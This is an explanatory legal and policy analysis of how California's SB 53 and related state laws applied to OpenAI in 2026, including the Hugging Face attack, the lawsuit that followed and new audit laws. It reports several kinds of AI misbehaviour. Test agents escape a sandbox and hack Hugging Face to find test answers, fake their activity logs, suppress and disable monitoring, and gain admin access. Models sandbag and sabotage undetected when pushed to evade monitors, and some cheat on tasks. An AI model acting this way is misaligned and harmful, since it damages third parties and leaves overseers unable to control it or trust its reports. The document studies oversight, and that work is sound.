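OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its protection against misalignment was incomplete. It monitored its staff's use of Codex, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring did not protect against harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". In a Safeguards Report, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match safeguards to each, and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses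 the report to decide whether to recommend deployment.

The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had given the model the rating without applying the safeguards the rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the complaint as being about the model's release. But the disputed promise concerns use inside the company, so a breach could have begun before the public launch.

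### Whether the wording was ambiguous

OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

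The framework gives this reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the relevant table, but in the column that describes risks, not the one that lists safeguards. The risk column describes two dangers. Criminals could use the model to carry out more and larger cyberattacks, and a model with long-range autonomy could bypass OpenAI's own controls. Safeguards against misalignment mainly address the second danger, so it makes sense to require them only when that danger can arise. But OpenAI did not include the condition in the list of safeguards, even though it specified there what kind of deployment each safeguard applied to.

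Another passage in the framework supports the critics' interpretation. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. There would be little reason to list it there if a lack of autonomy removed the need for these safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI should have written a Safeguards Report arguing, with evidence, that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long enough to cause severe harm.

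Outside readers were more certain about what the framework required after the dispute began than before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably". In February 2026 Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had found the company's explanations unconvincing. The critics' reading is more natural, but the 2025 post suggests there was some real doubt.

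Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI had broken its framework even under OpenAI's own reading of it, because the company could not rule out that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not say this explicitly, but it admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computing tasks. It had therefore been cautious about one uncertain ability but not the other.

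The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the problems in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. However, its tests used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage.

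This second argument is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's judgement than as proof of a violation. OpenAI's framework lets the company use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It does not clearly require OpenAI to assume that a model has long-range autonomy whenever the tests are inconclusive.

### What the attorney general would have to prove

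To win a case based on the February complaint, the attorney general would probably have to show that each of the following was more likely than not:

1. The Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for that purpose, until May. If OpenAI denied that the older document had this role, it would have to point to another published framework or admit that it had none, which would itself be a violation.
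2. SB 53 covered GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was not among the three that CSIS estimated in May 2026 to be above the compute threshold, so the state would need OpenAI's training records.
3. OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale. Statements that Mowshowitz quotes would help here, because OpenAI said the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment.
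4. The promise applied to a model without long-range autonomy, or else GPT-5.3-Codex had it.
5. OpenAI's safeguards fell short of the promised standard.

The last point would normally be very hard to prove, because OpenAI's standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a misaligned model, which the 2025 forum post calls "super vague". But here the attorney general could cite OpenAI's admission about its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the admission concerned one safeguard and that others, such as training the model to behave well, made up for it.

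OpenAI could still be liable even if it showed that it had sincerely misread its framework, because SB 53's good-faith defence applies to misleading statements, not to failures to follow a framework. A court could, however, treat an honest mistake as less severe and impose a smaller fine.

### The missing assessments for GPT-6 Astra

By September OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so it was clear which document bound the company. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not assigned any of the framework's risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The main allegation was that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control, the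 risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish details of its risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model. It also says it currently estimates the severity and likelihood of harm from loss of control. Together, these statements are a fairly clear promise to publish something about loss-of-control risk with each covered model.

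The commitment to assign tiers is weaker. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". It never expressly promises to publish a model's tier. Forlini describes three tiers in every risk category, but the framework sets out none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI could therefore omit a tier number without clearly breaking a commitment, though omitting the whole assessment would be harder to justify.

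OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings in its system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This suggests that OpenAI thinks an assessment under the Preparedness Framework also satisfies the newer document.

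That position is reasonable for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, which defines that level almost identically to the top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework, so readers can work out the tier themselves. They cannot do this for loss of control, because the older Preparedness Framework has no matching category. It measures whether a model can speed up AI research, which is one possible cause of losing control, but the Midas Project says it does not assess loss of control itself.

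OpenAI's best defence may be that it published relevant findings under other headings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI could argue that these findings are "details" of a loss-of-control assessment.

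The published findings do not show how serious OpenAI considered the risk. One condition for the second loss-of-control tier is that a model can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". When told to try, Astra sometimes succeeded at some kinds of evasion. OpenAI had to decide whether that counted as reliable, and a published tier would have revealed its answer. The answer also matters for safety, because OpenAI says it reviews a model's tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The system card's change log lists six updates up to 29 September, and none mentions risk tiers.

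The attorney general could pursue this complaint in two ways, depending on what OpenAI did internally. If OpenAI assessed Astra's loss-of-control risk under its framework but did not publish a summary, it may have broken SB 53's rule on transparency reports. If it made no such assessment, it may have failed to follow its framework. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, if either did.

The state would also have to show that OpenAI had not published the assessment elsewhere, since OpenAI's promise allows for "other reporting". For at least the claim about the transparency report, the state would also have to prove that Astra had passed the compute threshold. OpenAI could dispute the count of three violations by arguing that the GPT-5.6 preview and GPT-5.6 were the same model.

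### How unclear wording affects enforcement

In the February dispute, the framework's wording has two fairly definite meanings, and a court could choose between them. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. The attorney general could ask a court to do the same here, because OpenAI wrote the framework alone and could have clarified it before using the model widely. OpenAI could reply that a framework is not a contract and that the state should not fine a company for breaking an unclear rule.

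Phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable" leave the decision to the company, so a court cannot settle a case by choosing between two meanings. The state would have to show that OpenAI's decision was unreasonable, and it would need evidence about what was practicable inside OpenAI at the time.

Precise promises are easier to enforce, but a company can still dispute when they apply. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay for the Midas Project, gives an example from before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit did not apply to coding models.

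Gallagher describes a similar dispute over Google's commitment to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google did not publish new evaluations with the update. It first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said that it had also run additional ones.

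In all these cases the company decided whether its own promise applied, and no independent body could rule on that before the model's release. This matters most when a promise depends on a capability that nobody can measure well. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. OpenAI was in a similar position in February, because a finding that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not yet have.

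OpenAI also supplied much of the evidence against itself, and the Midas Project's case would have been much weaker without the note about ambiguity and the admission about monitoring. Mowshowitz observed that enforcing SB 53 in this case would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A rival that had promised less, or disclosed less about its monitoring, would have been safer from prosecution. The law's ban on misleading statements only partly corrects this, because a company can often leave out a weakness without saying anything false.

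OpenAI could have avoided the February dispute by first changing its framework and justifying the change, but that would not have made GPT-5.3-Codex any safer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

### The state's response

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating OpenAI. It said the same policy covered current and potential investigations, so its refusal to comment is little evidence either way.

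The February dispute resurfaced after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for internal use. In September OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework required safeguards for the internal use of Astra because of the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously", which is consistent with its claim in February that both conditions must hold. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack under the Unfair Competition Law.

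## The Hugging Face attack: an incident below SB 53's reporting threshold, and the lawsuit that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long task by itself. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because most of the law's reporting categories apply only after someone has been hurt. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack under older, more general laws.

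### The attack and how it became known

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to attack another company.

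The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). OpenAI later gave METR limited access to investigate. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that METR found about 1,200 agents had come across a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack.

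Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

### The four categories applied to the attack

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, compared the attack with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it. Three of the four categories require actual harm:

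1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The attack injured nobody, and there is no public sign that OpenAI's weights left the company.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the listed causes, but the damage here was far too small.
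3. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the words, yet the category does not apply.

The fourth category, deception of the developer, requires no injury. It has three conditions, and an incident must meet them all.

First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this had happened. The agents had got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every means available, and public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The case that they had deceived OpenAI, which was monitoring them, became stronger in late August, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

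The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording is narrower. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as is publicly known, not to make the agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the attack arguably met this condition.

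They found the last condition hardest to satisfy. It requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that can hack by itself could do more damage than one that cannot, but most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the damage it could do. An attack with limited financial harm and no injuries seemed to them much less severe than the mass harm described in the statute.

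The opposing argument is reasonable, because SB 53's list of causes includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the July attack involved both. An official could infer that agents able to attack a technology company could also attack a hospital network. But OpenAI could dispute the word "increased" if the danger already existed and the attack only revealed it.

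An official could not settle questions like these without details that only the developer has. Arnold and Llerena objected that incident reporting is meant to produce this information, so the law should not require anyone to have it before reporting. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first judgement and has a reason to resolve doubts in its own favour, though a large developer risks a fine if a court later disagrees.

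New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, so their reporting rules would have raised the same doubts.

### The Cal OES statement and Wiener's response

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. His conclusion was firmer than Arnold and Llerena's. Snow spoke before METR published its finding about the faked logs, so he may have had less evidence of deception than the public has now.

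A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but it is a weaker reason to ignore an attack that an AI company's own models carried out than it would be to ignore the theft of the company's customer list.

At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The public cannot easily find out, because Cal OES receives incident reports and summaries of in-house risk through a confidential portal. If OpenAI assessed the dangers of its internal testing, it may have described them in one of those summaries, which have no injury threshold.

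In July Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law and that he had worked hard to produce a bill Newsom would sign. In September he told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener, who was running for Congress, added that events had proved his critics wrong.

Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI, and proposed an institute to oversee reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

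### Whether the earlier bills would have caught it

Wiener is probably right about reporting, though this is less certain than he suggests. The enrolled SB 1047 made an incident reportable if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. The attack fits two of them, neither of which required proof of deception. The agents acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly enough to let hundreds of agents out.

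The remaining dispute would have been about the words "demonstrably increases". SB 1047 did not require the increase to be material, and its damage threshold was $500 million, half of SB 53's. But OpenAI could still have argued that the attack exposed an existing risk without adding to it. California could have replied that hundreds of uncontrolled agents on the internet were an added risk while they were active. The state's argument seems better, but no court has interpreted the phrase.

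The New York bill of June 2025 fits the facts more closely because it covered the same kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An incident could qualify by revealing an increased risk, so the state would not have had to show that the attack itself caused the increase. OpenAI would very likely have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it had happened.

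Both answers assume that at least one of the models was above the bills' compute threshold, which outsiders cannot verify.

A duty to report would have changed little about how quickly California heard of this attack, because OpenAI disclosed it five days after Hugging Face did, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for incidents it covers. A warning about earlier events would have been more valuable. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, and Reuters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If a lower threshold had alerted the state to those events in the spring, officials could have asked OpenAI about its test environment before the July attack. However, OpenAI could have reported an escape only if it had recognised the activity as one.

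Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, the short report it requires would not have answered the main questions about it. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could answer only some of these questions. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and at OpenAI's request they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded.

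Supporters of SB 1047 also claim that it might have prevented the attack. Calvin told Mission Local that the bill would have required audits and measures against loss of control. Its ban on unreasonably dangerous models would not have helped, because it exempted use for training and evaluation, and the agents escaped from an evaluation. The bill's more relevant duties would have required OpenAI to take reasonable care, keep the ability to shut its models down, and, from 2026, let an auditor check its compliance every year. An auditor might have noticed a poorly monitored test environment, but test environments can change every week between annual audits.

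### The worry about trivial reports

The main argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would send the state too many unimportant reports. AI models misbehave often. A few months before the attack, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web application made a screenshot of a fake version instead. If developers had to report every unrequested action, most reports to Cal OES would describe minor incidents like this one, and its staff might overlook the serious cases. Companies would also have a reason to monitor their own models less closely, since they would have to report whatever they found.

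This is a good argument against reporting all misbehaviour, but a law could still require reports of some incidents before anyone is injured. Arnold and Llerena would require reports on events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. At a minimum, they would include the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, even if nobody is harmed. A simpler rule could require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's computers without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the fake screenshot.

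Arnold and Llerena also suggest ways to keep the work manageable:

- Developers could send brief notice of an incident while they are still dealing with it, and fuller details afterwards.
- They could group less urgent events into periodic reports.
- An agency with the power to make rules could drop a type of event from the list once people understood it well.
- Minimum standards for risk assessments would stop companies from avoiding reports by testing less.

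OpenAI's figures suggest that a lower threshold would produce a modest number of reports. The attorney general says the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If they all happened in 2026, that is fewer than two a week. Other developers would add to the total, but an agency with a few specialists could read that many short reports. OpenAI also seems willing to accept a lower threshold for itself. In a framework for disclosing such incidents, published on 16 September, it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

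### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and subpoenaed documents from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a coalition of 15 states that asked the company to account for the breach. On 16 November Bonta became the first to sue over the cyberattacks, filing in San Francisco Superior Court against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC.

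One of Bonta's two claims relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI will probably reply that testing dangerous abilities is valuable, and that a test with the filters on would not measure them. The state's stronger point is its allegation that OpenAI both removed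 the filters and ran the unfiltered models in an exploitable environment without proper oversight.

### The alleged gap between assurances and practice

In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to hold them. He says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also cites OpenAI's own account that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That account, if true, is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight.

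The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Both descriptions could be accurate. Nobody had publicly reported an autonomous attack by AI agents on this scale, but smaller escapes were a warning that one was possible. The court may have to decide how much OpenAI knew about those escapes, which is one of the subjects METR and Redwood agreed not to cover.

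The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to databases of code, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that they obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also notes that the company reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That discovery may be closer to SB 53's fourth category than the Hugging Face attack was, because it directly concerned the company's ability to monitor agents deployed internally. OpenAI would still have had to report it only if the agents had used deception and had demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

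The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta's public statement described these as "80 known incidents", and his office also wrote of "at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint describes the figure as higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

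If none of these losses of control injured anyone, the law's loss-of-control category did not require OpenAI to report any of them to Cal OES. The figure became public because the attorney general had begun an investigation, but the state says it still did not get the details. The complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting the inquiry by answering subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications".

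### The remedies sought and the place of SB 53

Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop violating the law and to make its development and testing safe. He also wants the company to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The penalties could be small. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total would be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer. The court's order would matter more for safety than the penalties. A judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was safe enough would have to consider what safeguards the testing needed, which no official can do under SB 53.

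The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance section, but not SB 53. News reports describe the same two claims. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a business practice as "unlawful" if it violates another statute.

Snow's statement at the August hearing makes it hard to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to report the attack, but it does not rule out other violations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. This alleged conduct resembles departing from a published framework and making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, both of which SB 53 prohibits.

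Both would be harder to prove under SB 53 than under the older laws. The state would need to show that the models were above the compute threshold and that the broken policies were part of OpenAI's legal framework, which covers in-house use only "in some cases". It would also have to connect the misleading statements to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state would only need to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public.

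Bonta warns of possible attacks on power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions, while Cal OES treated the Hugging Face attack as below the reporting threshold. The two positions are legally compatible because a public nuisance does not have to threaten a billion dollars of damage. But California is arguing that OpenAI's testing endangers the public after telling the legislature that the most serious known example was not reportable.

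### OpenAI's answer

According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

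Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they should not have, so OpenAI has some reason to complain of being singled out. But this argument is weaker as a defense against liability, because if every major developer knew that agents could escape, the state can more easily show that OpenAI should have expected it.

As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures, so other developers may publish less. A clear duty to report would reduce that problem, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping quiet.

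No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK described the case. On 22 November Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

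## The 2026 turn to audits: Illinois SB 315, California's auditor laws and proposals to amend SB 53

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer obeys the law and follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September, but neither requires developers to hire one. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state laws of this kind.

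| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A yearly independent audit | State-designated "independent verification organizations" | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Must a developer use it? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No, but a developer that wants a covered audit must use a registered auditor |
| Subject of the audit | Compliance with the developer's main duties, including its own framework | Risks of an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law |
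| Who receives the results | The public and the state, with redactions | No rule | The audited company |
| Date | From 1 January 2028 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |

### Who must comply in Illinois, and from when

State senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored SB 315 with support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate on 21 May and 110 to 0 in the House on 27 May. AI companies backed the bill, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

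Illinois SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes most of its text from California's and New York's laws. It uses the compute threshold, revenue test, definition of catastrophic risk and list of ten subjects for the framework from California's SB 53. Like New York, Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, requires large developers to register, and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

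California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts one among the ways Illinois goes beyond California. Illinois's additions for whistleblowers are smaller. Covered employees can use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline and report directly to the state's emergency management agency, which also receives the incident reports.

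The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Legislators had first planned to start in 2027, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report from My Rewind 93.5. They also clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information after Anthropic, the emergency management agency and others raised concerns.

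From 2028, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 would arguably comply, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

### What the Illinois auditor does

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings.

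The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that includes:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
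- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real responsibility;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

The Illinois audit is broader than the one California's legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025, which concerned only the developer's own protocol. An Illinois auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the audit clause. That section also covers transparency reports, summaries of in-house risk and the ban on misleading statements.

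Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident. The auditor would still look at how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must cover this.

### Compliance or adequacy

The Act calls for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". One of those requirements is that a large developer comply with its own framework. No clause requires the auditor to assess whether the framework would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.

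Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards only when a model can guide a novice through 90 per cent of the steps to making a dangerous virus. The developer's tests put a new model at 85 per cent, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards. If staff ran the promised tests honestly, the auditor should report that the developer complied. An auditor who thought the 90 per cent threshold was reckless would have no duty to write that down.

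The framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model. An auditor can therefore check that the review took place, but the developer still decides what counts as adequate.

The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a better way to examine the substance of a company's safety claims. If a company announces that its filters reliably stop people from getting help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance with the ban has to look at the evidence for the filters to judge whether the claim is materially false. But a company can avoid this inquiry by claiming less, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

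An auditor could also find that a framework leaves out part of a required subject. For example, OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", while the law requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general. Such a finding would not show how well the framework protects anyone.

Even an audit limited to compliance would cover much that outsiders cannot see. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, they had no way to know how widely OpenAI used the model internally or what safeguards it had in place, but an auditor could have found out. The auditor would also have had to choose between two readings of OpenAI's promise while working for OpenAI.

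Unlike the removed California clause, the Illinois law does not require auditors to identify promises that are too vague to check. Auditors can recommend better processes for ensuring compliance, which may lead some to criticise vague wording.

### Who sees the report, and what follows from it

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as under SB 53, and has the same duty to explain the redactions.

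The state has no clear right to unredacted audit reports. One clause gives officials access to the reports on request, but "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general may need to use investigative powers from other laws to get them.

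An unfavourable audit report does not by itself stop a release or trigger a penalty, but it may give the attorney general evidence that the developer departed from its framework, which is a violation. Failing to have the audit done is also a violation. A favourable report does not give the developer legal immunity.

Illinois's audits may matter more in other states than in Illinois. The three states require frameworks on the same ten subjects, so a developer can use one document in all three. If an Illinois audit found that a company had skipped a promised test, California's attorney general could use the published report in a case under SB 53.

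DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's audit requirement as the only one in a US AI law. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would impose a similar requirement but is far from approval, while a Massachusetts bill leaves outside evaluation optional, according to CSIS. Virginia has told state officials to study whether independent verification organisations would work.

### California's two auditor laws

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405.

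SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to choose independent verification organisations. These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying suitable ways to measure them. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

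Each organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, its governance and certain changes in its funding, but it need not report its findings about any model.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no one has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit in order to develop or deploy AI. The state does not endorse a model by designating the auditor that assesses it.

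If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a hospital sued because a developer's model had shut down its computers, the developer could cite an audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the hospital could reply that the auditor never tested the model for that danger.

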